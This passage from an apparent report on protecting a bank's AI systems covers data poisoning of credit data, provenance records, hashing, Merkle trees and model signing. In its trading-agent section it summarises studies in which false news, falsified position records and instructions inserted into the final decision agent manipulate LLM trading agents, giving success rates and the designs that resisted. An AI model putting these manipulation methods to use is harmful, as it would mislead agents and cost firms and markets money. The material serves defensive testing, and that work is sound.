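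To explain this, Halder and colleagues analysed a form of linear regression that limits the influence of extreme values. They used a number q that is smaller when extreme values are more common. If the amount of data grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, a equals q/(q + 2). If data is plentiful, a equals 2 − 2/q. With q = 4, a is about 0.67 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

Suppose the example bank finds that poisoning 5% of its rows adds 10 points of error, and wants to estimate the effect of poisoning 0.1%. With a = 2, the added error is 0.004 points, which the bank could ignore. With a = 0.67, it is about 0.7 points. The theory doesn't give the exponent for a real credit model, but the gap between these estimates is a good reason to test low rates directly.

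### Trading agents that read false news

A trading agent can lose money even if no one alters its training data. Yan, Mei and colleagues (*TradeTrap*, 2025), Na, Wang and colleagues (*Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, 2026), and Wang and Saxena (*Fake News, Real Crashes*, 2026) all gave false news to agents built on language models.

All three studies used backtests, which replay historical prices and calculate what an agent's orders would have earned. The simulated trades could not move prices. Yan et al. and Na et al. also left out trading costs.

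| | Yan and colleagues | Na and colleagues | Wang and Saxena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | One that chooses its own steps and one that follows fixed stages | Teams of agents using GPT-4.1 or Qwen3 models | Mainly a single agent using GPT-4o-mini |
| Market data | October; about 100 Nasdaq shares | January to March 2026; four US shares and bitcoin | Two months; 15 US shares, six of them in the test of profits |
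| False input | Invented news and social media posts | Invented stories in place of 10% of news articles | Invented items added to the news |
| Effect on returns | Monthly return of the flexible agent fell from 11.59% to 5.26% | Lead over simply holding the asset fell from 4.6–12.3 points to between −0.4 and 3.1 (GPT-4.1, false good news) | Average change of +$1,309 after repeated false good news and −$309 after repeated false bad news, on $10,000 of capital |

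In Yan and colleagues' test, the flexible agent earned 7.81% with no news, which was less than it earned with real news but more than with false news. On its starting capital of $5,000, it earned about $317 less with false news than with real news. The agent with fixed stages earned 5.83% on false news, which the researchers describe as close to its normal result. But in their other tests it earned under 1% without any attack, so the comparison can't establish that the design resisted false news.

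The largest loss came from a false record of the agent's own holdings. In one test, the fixed-stage agent's records were altered to show that it still owned shares it had already sold. It kept selling them, which created a growing bet on falling prices while the market rose, and it lost 61% of its capital. When the flexible agent's holdings were falsely recorded as zero, it kept buying the same share. That share happened to go up, so the agent's return rose from 7.81% to 9.83%. A bank that monitored only profits would have caught the first failure, but it might have mistaken the second for good performance and rewarded it.

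The example bank's inventory should therefore include the trading agent's record of its own positions, which is easy to forget because the bank produces it itself.

Na and colleagues measured how often false news moved a decision to the one the attacker wanted, leaving out days when the agents would have made that decision anyway. With false stories in 10% of the articles, the rate was about 20%. Raising the share to 80% increased the rate only to 30.6% in the test with false good news. An attacker who could insert instructions for the last agent in the chain, which made the final decision, succeeded at least 95% of the time. That attacker needs access inside the firm's system, so this figure is of little use for estimating the danger from a news feed.

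For most kinds of attack, the typical successful change to a single decision moved the portfolio's value by $0. Telling an agent to sell a share it doesn't own, for example, has no effect if the agent isn't allowed to bet on falling prices. Only sustained false news produced the losses in the table.

### Which designs resisted

Studies differ on whether any one arrangement of agents reliably filters out false news. In one part of Wang and Saxena's study, false information changed a single agent's decision 75% of the time. When three analyst agents reported to a fourth, which summarized their views for the trader, the rate fell to 9%. When the three analysts debated instead, it stayed at 74%, because the debate produced apparent agreement on the false story.

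Na and colleagues also tested a team whose analysts reported to one decision-maker. With GPT-4.1 and false bad news, this was the most vulnerable of their four designs, though it failed on only 5.6% of days. A majority vote reduced that to 0.7%. But with false good news, the vote failed on 44.2% of days, compared with 23.6% for the single decision-maker. At least one of the other analysts often wanted to buy already, so the attacker needed only one more vote.

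The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Wang and Saxena counted any change of decision, while Na and colleagues counted a change only if it matched the attacker's target. The false news also reached different parts of the teams. The example bank can't rely on these results to choose a safe design, so it has to test its own with both false good news and false bad news.

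The effect also depends on the agent's situation at the time. In one of Wang and Saxena's tests, a panel of invented market indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had been about to do nothing, but only 12% when it had been about to buy. A test run only on a single quiet afternoon could easily miss this difference.

Better models lowered the rate but were still vulnerable. On five strong attacks, the rate was 65% for GPT-4o-mini, 44% for the larger GPT-4o and 45% for the newer GPT-5. Presentation made more difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ignored the false item every time a label marked it as adversarial but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same item appeared as an ordinary headline. False news doesn't come with a label in practice, so the bank should leave labels out of its tests.

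Wang and Saxena's results also illustrate why profit is a poor measure of whether an attack worked. A single false item changed the final balance by an average of $30 or $125, depending on its direction, and both changes were gains. Repeated false good news produced a larger average gain, mostly from one share that rose strongly. These gains depended on how the market happened to move, but the attacker still controlled the agent's trades. Each item of repeated false good news made the agent place orders worth about $16,000 of the $20,000 it could spend.

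### False headlines that moved real prices

In a backtest, no other traders respond to the false headline, so the agent trades at that day's historical price. In a real market, others may react first, in which case the agent buys after the price has jumped and sells after it has fallen back.

This happened to traders on 7 April 2025, during a steep fall in share prices over new US tariffs. Posts on X claimed that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had said the president was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. Hassett had given a television interview that morning but had not said this. The business channel CNBC aired the claim, and the news agency Reuters repeated it, citing CNBC. US share indices rose by several per cent within minutes, then lost most of the gain when the White House denied the report. The episode lasted about half an hour.

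A rule that required two reputable outlets to agree would not have helped, because Reuters got the claim from CNBC. The number of independent origins matters more than the number of sources, as with credit scores bought through a reseller. The claim also sounded plausible, and two days later the president did announce a 90-day pause for most countries.

Wang and Saxena describe an earlier case, from April 2013, in which hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. The message came from the agency's real account, so checking the account name would not have revealed that it was false.

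These events suggest that the backtests understate the loss from a headline that many traders believe, and may overstate the loss from one that only one firm's agent reads. In the second case, the price would barely move and the agent could reverse its trade for little more than the trading costs. Wang and Saxena warn that many agents reading the same feed could all trade in the same direction at once. They found that the same false items often changed the decisions of four models from three companies, but they did not simulate the effect on prices.

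### The alleged poisoning of March 2025

An Atlantic Council article alleges an attack on Western institutions that, if it happened, would be the most relevant case. According to the article, the institutions detected unusual events in algorithmic trading, which suggested that attackers had subtly altered data and market signals. The changes reportedly distorted the predictions of the institutions' models, created small opportunities for profit and undermined confidence in their risk models.

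The public account does not identify the institutions, the markets, the altered data or the investigators, and it gives no amount for the losses. The details may be confidential, since banks have good reasons to keep quiet about an attack, but without them outsiders can't check the claim.

Even the article's wording leaves doubt about whether there was an attack, because the institutions detected unusual trading and someone inferred an attack from it. Unusual trading also has ordinary causes, such as a faulty program, a vendor's error or another firm's large order. To distinguish an attack from these, an investigator would need the data as it arrived, the same data from an independent source, and a record of which models used it. The article doesn't mention any such evidence.

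The article is also unclear about the kind of attack. It uses the term "poisoning", but altered market signals that mislead a working model would be false inputs.

The experiments make such an attack plausible, but they are not evidence that it happened. The example bank can use the claim as a scenario for an exercise, but not to estimate how often attacks occur or what they cost, because the claim contains no figure for either.

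### An estimate for the example bank

For a single incident, the bank can start from a simple product:

damage = decisions made before anyone notices × share of decisions changed × average cost of a changed decision

Suppose a bank uses a corrupted batch of credit files. It handles 200 applications a day, takes 30 days to notice the problem, and has found in its own test that a similar corruption changes 2% of decisions. It would make 120 wrong decisions on 6,000 applications. At an average cost of £600 each, the damage would be £72,000.

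The average cost of an error depends on the type of error. A wrongly approved loan can cost the bank most of the money it lent, while a wrongly refused one costs it only the profit it would have made. The refused applicant's loss doesn't appear in the bank's accounts, so the bank should report the number of people affected alongside the amount in pounds.

The bank should assume that an attack on the trading agent will work and estimate how much the agent could lose before its limits stop it. An average success rate is the wrong figure to use because an attacker can choose the headline, the share and the moment, and can try again after a failure. If the agent is allowed to hold £1 million of shares, and buys that amount after a false headline has raised the price by 3%, it loses about £30,000 when the price falls back. A limit of £100,000 on trades based on one unconfirmed report would reduce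 the loss to about £3,000, but would also reduce profits when the report is true.

Damage from the operations assistant is harder to estimate, because the bank can't inspect the data that the outside developer used. Hu and colleagues argue that, since nobody can guarantee clean training data, it is more practical to check an agent's actions before they run. The bank can similarly base its estimate on what the assistant is allowed to do. If an engineer has to approve every restart, the worst likely result is a bad restart that the engineer mistakenly approves. If the assistant can restart any server by itself, the bank should work out the cost of losing all of them at once.

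None of these figures includes the chance that an incident happens in a given year, which can't be estimated from the experiments. The bank can still use the figures to compare protections. If a new check shortened the time to notice a corrupted credit batch from 30 days to 10, the damage would fall from £72,000 to £24,000. If the check cost £16,000 a year, it would pay for itself by catching one such batch every three years.

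## Recording where data came from

To find every model and decision that a corrupted batch of credit files affected, the example bank needs a record of where the batch came from and where it went. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion samples that developers use to train image generators. Nobody could list all the generators derived from the dataset, according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026).

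### What a provenance record contains

A usable record lists the source of the data, the time of collection, the legal basis for using it, each transformation, the person or system responsible, and the datasets and models derived from it.

Even the term "source" needs a definition. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) asked 22 annotators to check descriptions of 102 datasets, including the name of each publisher. Some took "publisher" to mean the site that hosts the dataset, while others took it to mean the venue that published the paper or the authors' employer. Their agreement score was −0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The example bank avoids this ambiguity by recording the producer and the seller separately, as it does in its inventory.

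The time of collection matters because a supplier can change its cleaning methods or the meaning of a field without announcing a new version. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend recording the state of the source when data is collected, including the version of its layout. They also point out that changing a data pipeline's settings, such as a rule for retrying failed downloads, can alter a training dataset even if the source and the training code stay the same. The record of each transformation should therefore include the versions of both its code and its settings.

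Here is the example bank's record for one monthly delivery from the credit bureau:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CB-2026-03 |
| Producer and seller | The credit bureau, from reports by lenders and debt collectors; bought directly |
| Contents | 1,000,000 credit files, with payments up to 28 February 2026; layout 14 |
| Supplier's software | Bureau release 2026.2 |
| Collected | 2 March 2026, 03:12 |
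| Hash | SHA-256, beginning 9f2c41; full value kept in a separate system |
| Legal basis | Legitimate interests; contract allows credit decisions and training of credit models |
| Transformation 1 | 2 March: conversion program 5.2.1, settings 88; 999,614 files accepted, 386 rejected for values out of range; produced converted table CT-2026-03 |
| Transformation 2 | 14 April: table-building program 2.9.0, settings 31; added application forms and repayments; produced training table TT-12 |
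| Transformation 3 | 20 April: training program 7.0.3, settings 12; produced scoring model 8 |
| Transformation 4 | 6 May: training program 7.0.3, settings 13; produced overdraft model 3 |
| Responsible | Nightly loading system, run by the credit data team (transformations 1 and 2); model team (3 and 4) |
| Derived datasets and models | CT-2026-03, TT-12, scoring model 8, overdraft model 3 |
| Live use | Scoring model 7, for decisions from 3 March to 1 April |
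| Known faults | None |

"Legitimate interests" is a ground in UK data protection law that can allow a firm to use personal data without asking for consent. The counts in transformation 1 are worth keeping because a jump in rejected files is often the first sign that the bureau has changed its layout.

A bank should generate the list of derived datasets and models automatically. When a program creates a table or model, it can log an entry showing which inputs it used, and the bank can later search those entries to produce the list. The NSA guidance recommends an append-only record, in which each change is added as a new entry and the old entries remain. A signature on each entry helps show that nobody has rewritten it.

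### The PROV model

*PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the web standards body W3C, provides a vocabulary for such histories. It has three main elements. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a table or a model. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an entity, an activity or another agent's actions.

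Because an entity has "fixed aspects," a thing that changes can count as a new entity. In one of W3C's examples, a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge are two entities, connected by the activity of driving. Likewise, if the bureau sends a corrected March batch, the bank records it as a new entity derived from the original. Overwriting the original file would destroy the evidence of what the bank's models were trained on.

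The bureau feed then becomes a small graph, in which each line is one activity:

- The conversion run used the March batch and produced the converted table.
- The table-building run used the converted table, the application forms and the repayment records, and produced the training table.
- The first training run used the training table and produced scoring model 8.
- The second training run used the training table and produced overdraft model 3.
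- Live scoring used the converted table and scoring model 7, and produced the credit decisions of March.

PROV links these to the agents responsible for them. The bureau is responsible for the March batch, and the model team is responsible for both training runs. The loading system carried out the conversion on behalf of the credit data team. PROV calls this delegation, and the team keeps some responsibility for the result.

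### Finding every model that one bad batch touched

Suppose the bureau reports in June that the March batch contained false debts. The bank starts a list with only that batch on it. It finds every activity that used something on the list, adds whatever those activities produced, and repeats this until there is nothing new to add.

The first round adds the converted table, and the second adds the training table and March's credit decisions. The third adds scoring model 8 and overdraft model 3, and later rounds add the decisions those models have made since. The credit team might have remembered its own scoring model, but it could easily have missed the overdraft model because that model never read the bureau's file directly.

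Scoring model 7 isn't on the list, because no activity that used the batch produced it. To find it, the bank also has to look for models that were used alongside anything on the list. Model 7 doesn't need retraining, but the bank has to review the decisions it made when its input included the false debts.

This search can list items that the false data never affected. W3C cautions that an activity may use one thing and produce another without the first affecting the second, as when a painter mixes a colour that never reaches the canvas. Similarly, a training run might open the whole training table but drop every row from March. The bank should treat everything on the list as suspect until an engineer has shown that the false data could not have affected it.

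The search can also leave out items it should list, which is more dangerous because the result still looks complete. If nobody recorded the second training run, the overdraft model won't appear on the list. The bank can look for gaps by running the search backwards from every model in use. If a model's history stops before it reaches an outside supplier, a customer or one of the bank's own measurements, a record is missing.

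### Four formats and what they leave out

PROV supplies a vocabulary, but somebody still has to collect the records. Several formats cover different parts of the work:

| Format | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLineage | Each run of a data program, with its inputs and outputs | Work done outside the connected programs; the legal basis, unless the bank adds it |
| Croissant | A dataset's creator, licence, files and columns; its origin, if the creator adds it | The models that later learn from the dataset |
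| Data and Trust Alliance standards | The origin, quality and intended use of data that firms exchange | The buyer's own processing and models |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | The datasets and models in a product, with their licences | Individual runs and monthly batches |

OpenLineage is the closest match for the transformations in the bank's record. According to the software vendor Atlan, a program sends an event when a run starts, completes, fails or aborts. The event contains the time, a unique ID for the run, the name of the job, and the input and output datasets. The LF AI & Data Foundation, which hosted the project, lists built-in support for Airflow, Spark, Flink and dbt, all common tools for scheduling and processing data. Firms can attach extra fields, so the example bank could add one for the legal basis.

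OpenLineage's *1.52.0* (2026) came out on 23 July and can link tables to the dashboards and notebooks that display them. The bank could use these links to find people who had read corrupted figures. Eight days later, Airflow's developers moved their connector to the new version, according to Apache Airflow's *Package apache-airflow-providers-openlineage* (2026). OpenLineage's *Monthly TSC meeting* notes list a steering committee member from Capital One Software, part of a large US bank. These facts are good evidence that the project is active, but they don't show how many banks have connected all their pipelines. The notes also record a discussion about tracking unstructured data on its way into generative AI. The example bank would need this tracking for the repair guides its operations assistant searches.

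Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. Version 1.1, published on 29 January 2026 by MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, can attach PROV statements to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires a name, a licence and a creator but only recommends PROV statements, so a valid Croissant file can contain nothing about where the data came from.

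MLCommons (2026) counted 700,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions, and the ODI, a British non-profit that promotes open data, put the number at over 800,000 on Hugging Face alone. Arda and colleagues explain that the sites hosting the datasets generate these descriptions automatically from the data files. Software can read column names and types from a file, but not who collected the data or how, so the counts don't show how many datasets have that information. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required authors submitting datasets in 2026 to supply this kind of information as well.

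Croissant's rules for live data also need care in finance. The specification gives the example of stock prices kept in one file per year, with new prices added daily. It advises against publishing a hash for the current year's file and says that adding prices should not change the dataset's version number. Records for two versions of the trading agent, trained a month apart, could therefore list the same dataset version even though the two learned from different prices. The example bank should instead use another layout the specification describes, with one finished file per day, so that each file can have a hash.

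The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, wrote its standards for data that passes between firms. The CDP Institute's *New Data Provenance Standards Launched* lists American Express and Mastercard among the members behind version 1.0.0. In March 2025 the standards organisation OASIS (2025) announced a committee to develop the standards further, with Cisco, IBM and Microsoft among the participants. The committee's first draft is dated 7 May 2026, and OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) set a 12 June deadline for comments. The example bank could already ask the bureau to fill in the fields with each delivery, but it should expect some fields to change.

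A bill of materials lists the components of a software product. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began with ordinary software, but CycloneDX has covered machine-learning models and datasets since version 1.5 (2023) and SPDX since version 3.0 (2024). Both formats suit the outside language model in the operations assistant, because the bank can ask the developer for one list per release. However, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that such formats assume reliable licence information exists. A bill of materials also can't provide a dataset's origin if the developer never knew it.

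The bank will probably need more than one of these formats, and they work together only if they all use the same name for the same thing. If the bureau calls its delivery CB-2026-03 and the loading system calls it "march_final", the bank will not be able to trace a bad batch between the bureau's records and its own.

### Recording by dataset, batch or row

The bank also has to decide how finely to record provenance. Suppose it holds 100 million rows of credit history, delivered in 100 monthly batches of a million rows each. A full record takes 2 kilobytes, roughly the length of the one above.

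| Level of detail | Storage |
|---|---|
| One record for the whole dataset | 2 kilobytes |
| One record per batch | 200 kilobytes |
| One record per batch, plus a 16-byte reference in each row | 1.6 gigabytes |
| One full record per row | 200 gigabytes |

The 16-byte reference consists of the batch number and the row's position in the original file. Rows from the same batch share a source, time and legal basis, so the reference gives the bank nearly everything a full record per row would, in less than a hundredth of the space.

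If the bank kept only one record for the whole dataset, a fault in March's data would cast doubt on all 100 million rows, but batch records would let it set aside only March's rows. Row references help when a fault affects a few people over many months, like the duplicated debts that Equifax took from March to November 2022 to remove. A bank with only batch records might have had to set aside nine batches, or nine million rows, to remove errors in a few people's files. With row references and a list of those people from Equifax, it could have removed only their rows.

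Storage is usually affordable, since even 200 gigabytes costs only a few pounds a month in the cloud. Keeping the references intact as programs combine the data is harder. A row in the training table has at least three sources: a credit file, an application form and a repayment history. Some steps also mix data from all the rows in a batch. If a program fills in missing incomes with the batch average, one false income slightly changes every filled-in row, and a reference to a single source is no longer accurate. For those steps, the bank has to record the whole batch as the source.

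Batch records with row references are a sensible default for the credit data, because a customer may demand a correction and supervisors may ask for lineage under principles such as BCBS 239, the Basel Committee's standard for banks' risk data. For prices, one record per feed per day is enough if the bank also keeps the number the exchange assigns to each message. A dataset that never changes, such as a saved copy of the labelled headlines, needs only one record until the bank finds individual rows it wants to remove.

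### How often public datasets lack an origin

Arda and colleagues checked the papers behind 602 datasets, most of them among the most downloaded on Hugging Face, for 30 pieces of information and found an average of 19.2 per paper. Over 90% of the papers covered the dataset's limitations, but fewer than 25% included when the data was collected. Without that information, the example bank could not tell whether its labelled headlines came from before or after a market crash.

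These figures have two limitations. The study ignored anything that appeared only on a dataset's web page, so some of the missing facts may exist elsewhere. A language model extracted the information from 500 of the papers without human review. In the 102 papers that people checked, the average was somewhat higher, at 21.7.

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined sites that host datasets and found the creators' names for 60% to 100% of datasets, depending on the site, but the funders' names for at most 16%. It found no information on how the creators handled older versions. Sites were much more likely to include information when they had a dedicated field for it. The example bank can apply this by adding an origin field to the form engineers fill in before loading a new dataset.

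The gap is wider for models. In August 2025, Jewitt and colleagues collected 152,246 models from Hugging Face, including only those that at least one user had liked and the models those were built on. They could trace at least one training dataset for only 39,942 of these, or 26%, even when they counted datasets named only by a model's ancestors. They found 12,514 dataset names but could not match 2,321 of them to a dataset on the site.

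Jewitt and colleagues also checked 1,015 datasets labelled as having a permissive licence, which allows reuse on a few conditions. The licence text was missing from 96.5% of them. Of the models trained on datasets that included both the licence and a copyright notice, only 27.59% kept the notice. A bank that copies "MIT licence" from a web page into its legal-basis field may therefore have recorded a licence for a dataset that doesn't contain the licence text.

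Wrong statements about where data came from are harder to count than missing ones. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) reports two datasets whose papers claimed one origin in the abstract and described another in the methods section. The auditors could catch these because the two passages disagreed, but they would have missed a false origin that was stated consistently throughout a paper.

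### How a bank's own records fail

Manual entries typically go wrong when an engineer in a hurry copies last month's record and forgets to change the program version. The loading system should fill in everything it can detect, such as times, versions and row counts, so that people enter only the purpose and the legal basis.

Asking a language model to fill in the rest is risky. The best system that Arda and colleagues tested scored 0.709 out of 1, and the systems tended to write something in fields that the source document did not document. An invented origin is worse than an empty field because nobody will look for the real one. The bank can let a model draft entries if each entry includes a quotation from the source and a person checks it.

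Editing data in a spreadsheet can break the record of where it came from without anyone noticing. Suppose an analyst exports the converted table, corrects 300 incomes by hand and uploads the result. OpenLineage may record the upload as a new dataset with no parent, leaving no record of which incomes changed or why. The bank should refuse uploads without a named parent dataset. If it also keeps the exported version, a program can compare the two files and list the 300 changes.

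Vendors sometimes refuse to reveal their sources, for commercial reasons or because their own suppliers forbid it. Crisanto and colleagues report that financial firms and their supervisors have limited visibility into data along the AI supply chain, and that market concentration among the main providers often makes this worse. A bank with few alternatives can't insist on full disclosure, but it can record "withheld by vendor" in the source field instead of leaving it blank. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* makes a similar recommendation for licences, because a reader can't tell whether an empty field means that no restriction exists or that nobody checked.

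Synthetic data can't be traced to its source if the bank records only the finished rows. Suppose the example bank trains a generator on its credit files to make 50,000 artificial applicants. No artificial applicant comes from any one customer, so the bank can't link it to a single source row. Instead, the bank has to record the generator as an entity, along with its training data, version and settings. A search from the bad March batch will then lead through the generator to the artificial applicants and any model trained on them. If a vendor made the synthetic data with its own generator, the bank can trace the data back only as far as the vendor.

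Most lineage records stop at the firm's boundary. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that the main attestation frameworks, SLSA and in-toto, can't represent the history of an AI system, which has many sources and crosses several organisations. A lender with flawless records could have listed the loans that Equifax's scoring error affected, but only after Equifax told it about the error.

This is why the bank's record has a line for the supplier's software. If the bureau sends its software release number with every batch and later admits that one release was faulty, the bank can search for that number and list the affected models the same day.

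## Proving that data has not been altered

The example bank's provenance record for its March credit files is only as reliable as the people and programs that can edit it. Someone who replaces the stored file can also change the row count and hash in the record, and the history will still look complete. To prevent this, the bank has to hash the data at each stage and store the hashes where nobody can change them undetected.

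### From delivery to training

The batch arrived on 2 March, and on 20 April the bank trained scoring model 8 on a table built from it. In those seven weeks, somebody could have replaced the batch, the converted table or the training table.

The loading system hashes the batch as soon as it arrives, before any other program opens it. If the hash no longer matches in April, someone has changed the file in storage. A hash taken a day late would not reveal changes made during that day.

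Next, the loading system checks the bureau's signature. This check fails if someone without the bureau's key substituted the file in transit. The system then signs the hash and the time of arrival with the bank's key. An intruder who replaces both the file and the stored hash can't produce a matching signature without the bank's key. The NSA guidance recommends signature methods that could withstand an attack by a quantum computer, which makes sense for credit records that the bank may have to prove are unaltered in ten years' time.

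An employee with access to the bank's key could still sign a replacement and destroy the original. The bank therefore writes each signed hash to an append-only log, in which every entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes its hash, which no longer matches the copy in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later entry, but the bank can expose this by sending the latest hash to its outside auditor each evening. The log doesn't contain the credit files, so the bank can still delete old files when the law requires it.

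The bank hashes the converted table again before it builds the training table on 14 April, and hashes the training table again before it trains the model on 20 April. It compares each hash with the log. These checks expose any data that someone swapped while it was in storage.

Each program that transforms the data also signs an attestation listing the hashes of its inputs and outputs, its version and its settings. If an analyst replaces the converted table with an edited spreadsheet and logs the new hash, the substitution is detectable because no attestation from the conversion program lists that hash as an output. The attestation also shows whether an unapproved version of the program was used, but not whether the approved version converts the data correctly.

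### Changes between the check and the use

A program can check a file and then read a different one. Suppose the training program hashes the data file at 09:00, finds that the hash matches the recorded one, and opens the file again at 09:05 to begin training. If someone replaces the file in those five minutes, the program will train on data it hasn't checked.

The program should instead read the data once, and hash and use that same copy. If the table is too large to hold in memory, the bank can store it where no account, including an administrator's, can overwrite it. The bank can also hash the table in blocks and check each block as the training program loads it.

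The trading agent can't wait for a daily file and its hash. Instead, the bank can hash each minute of price messages as the agent receives them and log the result. This lets the bank prove afterwards which prices the agent read, though it won't stop a bad trade.

### Mismatches with harmless causes

A hash can change even when nobody has tampered with the data. If a bank exports the same million rows in a different order, or writes 41.20 as 41.2, it gets a new hash. It can avoid these false alarms by agreeing on a fixed order and number format with its suppliers and hashing the data only in that form.

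Web pages are harder to handle. Most of the images that Carlini and colleagues rechecked no longer matched their hashes, and staff would soon ignore alerts that frequent. For its news articles, the bank could hash only the headline and text, so that a new advertisement doesn't change the hash. But a newspaper may also correct a mistake in the text, and then the version that fails the check is the better one. When an article no longer matches its hash, the bank should keep using the copy it reviewed until someone has compared the two versions.

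### Proving that one record belongs to a batch

A single hash is enough to check the whole March batch. But if a customer disputes a refusal, the bank may need to prove to an ombudsman what her file contained on 2 March. A Merkle tree lets the bank do this without handing over other customers' files.

To build the tree, the bank hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair, which halves the number of hashes. The bank repeats the pairing and hashing until only one hash, the root, is left, then puts the root in the log.

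With eight records, this takes three rounds. To prove that record 3 belongs to the set, the bank supplies the record, the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The ombudsman hashes record 3, combines the result with each supplied hash in turn, and compares the final hash with the logged root. If anyone had changed record 3, the final hash would not match the root.

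Each doubling of the set adds one hash to the proof. For a set of 1,048,576 (2^20) records, the proof needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, it takes 640 bytes, whereas a list of every record's hash would take about 34 megabytes.

One of the 20 hashes comes from another customer's record, and a recipient could try to guess that record's contents by hashing likely values. The bank can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it.

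### Stopping a supplier from showing different versions

A signature doesn't prevent a supplier from signing two versions of the same data. The supplier could send the example bank one price history for March and another bank a different one, and both signatures would be valid. Neither bank would notice unless they compared files.

With a public transparency log, customers don't have to compare hashes with one another. The vendor must enter the hash of every release in a log that anyone can read, and customers reject files whose hashes aren't in it. If the vendor logs two versions of the March history, anyone can see both entries. If it logs only one, any customer who receives the other rejects it. Web browsers already use logs like this to catch certificate authorities that issue false certificates.

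The log is itself a Merkle tree, and its operator regularly signs the latest root. A customer can ask for a short proof that its file is in the log, and for another that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. The operator could still keep two logs and show them to different customers. Customers can catch this by comparing the signed roots they have received, because two different signed roots for a log of the same length prove that the operator cheated. Alternatively, they can accept only roots that independent witnesses have also signed.

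Comparing hashes works best for data that every customer should receive in identical form. A credit bureau sends each bank records on a different selection of people, so the banks' files will have different hashes. The bureau could instead build one Merkle tree over its whole database each day, publish the root, and send each bank proofs for the records it bought. Sorting the tree by person would make it hard for the bureau to include two conflicting files on the same person unnoticed.

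*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes that model developers log the hashes of their training datasets before training begins, so that they can't change their account of the data after a problem emerges.

### in-toto, SLSA and model signing

Software developers already use standard formats for much of this work. With in-toto, the owner of a pipeline signs a plan that lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and which files it may use and produce. Each step then produces a signed statement with the hashes of its actual inputs and outputs. A checking program compares the statements with the plan and confirms that each step received what the previous one produced. Because in-toto can hash any file, it works for datasets as well as code.

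SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a buyer can rely on such statements. For software builds, level 1 requires a statement of how the producer built the software, and level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign that statement. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds separate from each other and keep the signing key away from the code it is building. The code-hosting site GitHub and npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, support SLSA statements that use the in-toto format.

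An SLSA statement can list a training run's dataset as an input. But version 1.0 of the specification requires only a best effort to list all inputs, even at level 3, so a model could come with a valid level 3 statement that leaves out its training data. If the example bank wants the dataset's hash in the statement, it has to put that in the contract.

OpenSSF Model Signing covers the finished model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed it with industry partners, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented it in June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The signing program hashes every file in a model and lists the files and hashes in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. One signature on the manifest covers the whole model, including small settings files that a buyer might forget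 to check.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has also worked with Google to integrate signing into Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets. These examples concern models, but the 2025 SciPy conference talk *From Model to Trust* extends the method to datasets. The example bank could use it to sign a folder of training tables.

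A signature on a model does not prove that it was trained properly. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a model's hash identifies the file but not how it was trained. With ordinary software, a buyer can sometimes rebuild the program from its source code and compare hashes. Training rarely gives exactly the same result twice, because small differences in the order of calculations add up over millions of steps, so the hashes would usually differ even if the developer had described the training honestly. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using hashes for repeatable steps, such as converting data, and other kinds of evidence for the training itself.

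### Stolen keys and compromised pipelines

With SLSA and in-toto, the buyer has to trust whoever signs the statements. Early in 2026, attackers compromised the release pipeline of LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models, and published a version that stole passwords and keys. Cesarano and Monperrus cite this attack as a case where the signatures were valid because the legitimate pipeline had produced the malicious release. Keeping the signing key in a tamper-resistant device stops a thief from copying it, but an intruder who controls the pipeline can still use the device to sign.

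Short-lived keys reduce the damage if a key is stolen. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, issues certificates that expire within minutes and ties them to an account, such as a work email address. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduced the project's model-signing program, which checks a signature against the identity the buyer expects. Someone who takes over the account can still sign, but Sigstore's public log lets the owner look for signatures that nobody at the company made.

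The log also makes it easier to recover from a stolen key. Suppose the credit bureau discovers in June that someone stole its key on 10 April. Without a log, the example bank couldn't tell whether a signature dated March was genuine, because a thief can write any date on a forgery. If the bank logged the March batch on 2 March, it knows the signature came before the theft and has to recheck only the batches logged after 10 April.

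### Hardware that attests to what ran

A bank that rents computers to train a model may not want to rely on the cloud company's word about what ran on them. It can instead use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that encrypts the data in use and prevents the computer's operator from reading or changing it. When the software starts, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Before sending any data, the bank compares this hash with that of the software it approved.

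The signed hash covers only the loaded software, so the program itself has to produce evidence about the data. The bank can write its training program to hash each table as it reads it and to include those hashes and the finished model's hash in a signed report. Anyone relying on the report needs to inspect the program first, because the hardware will also attest to a faulty program.

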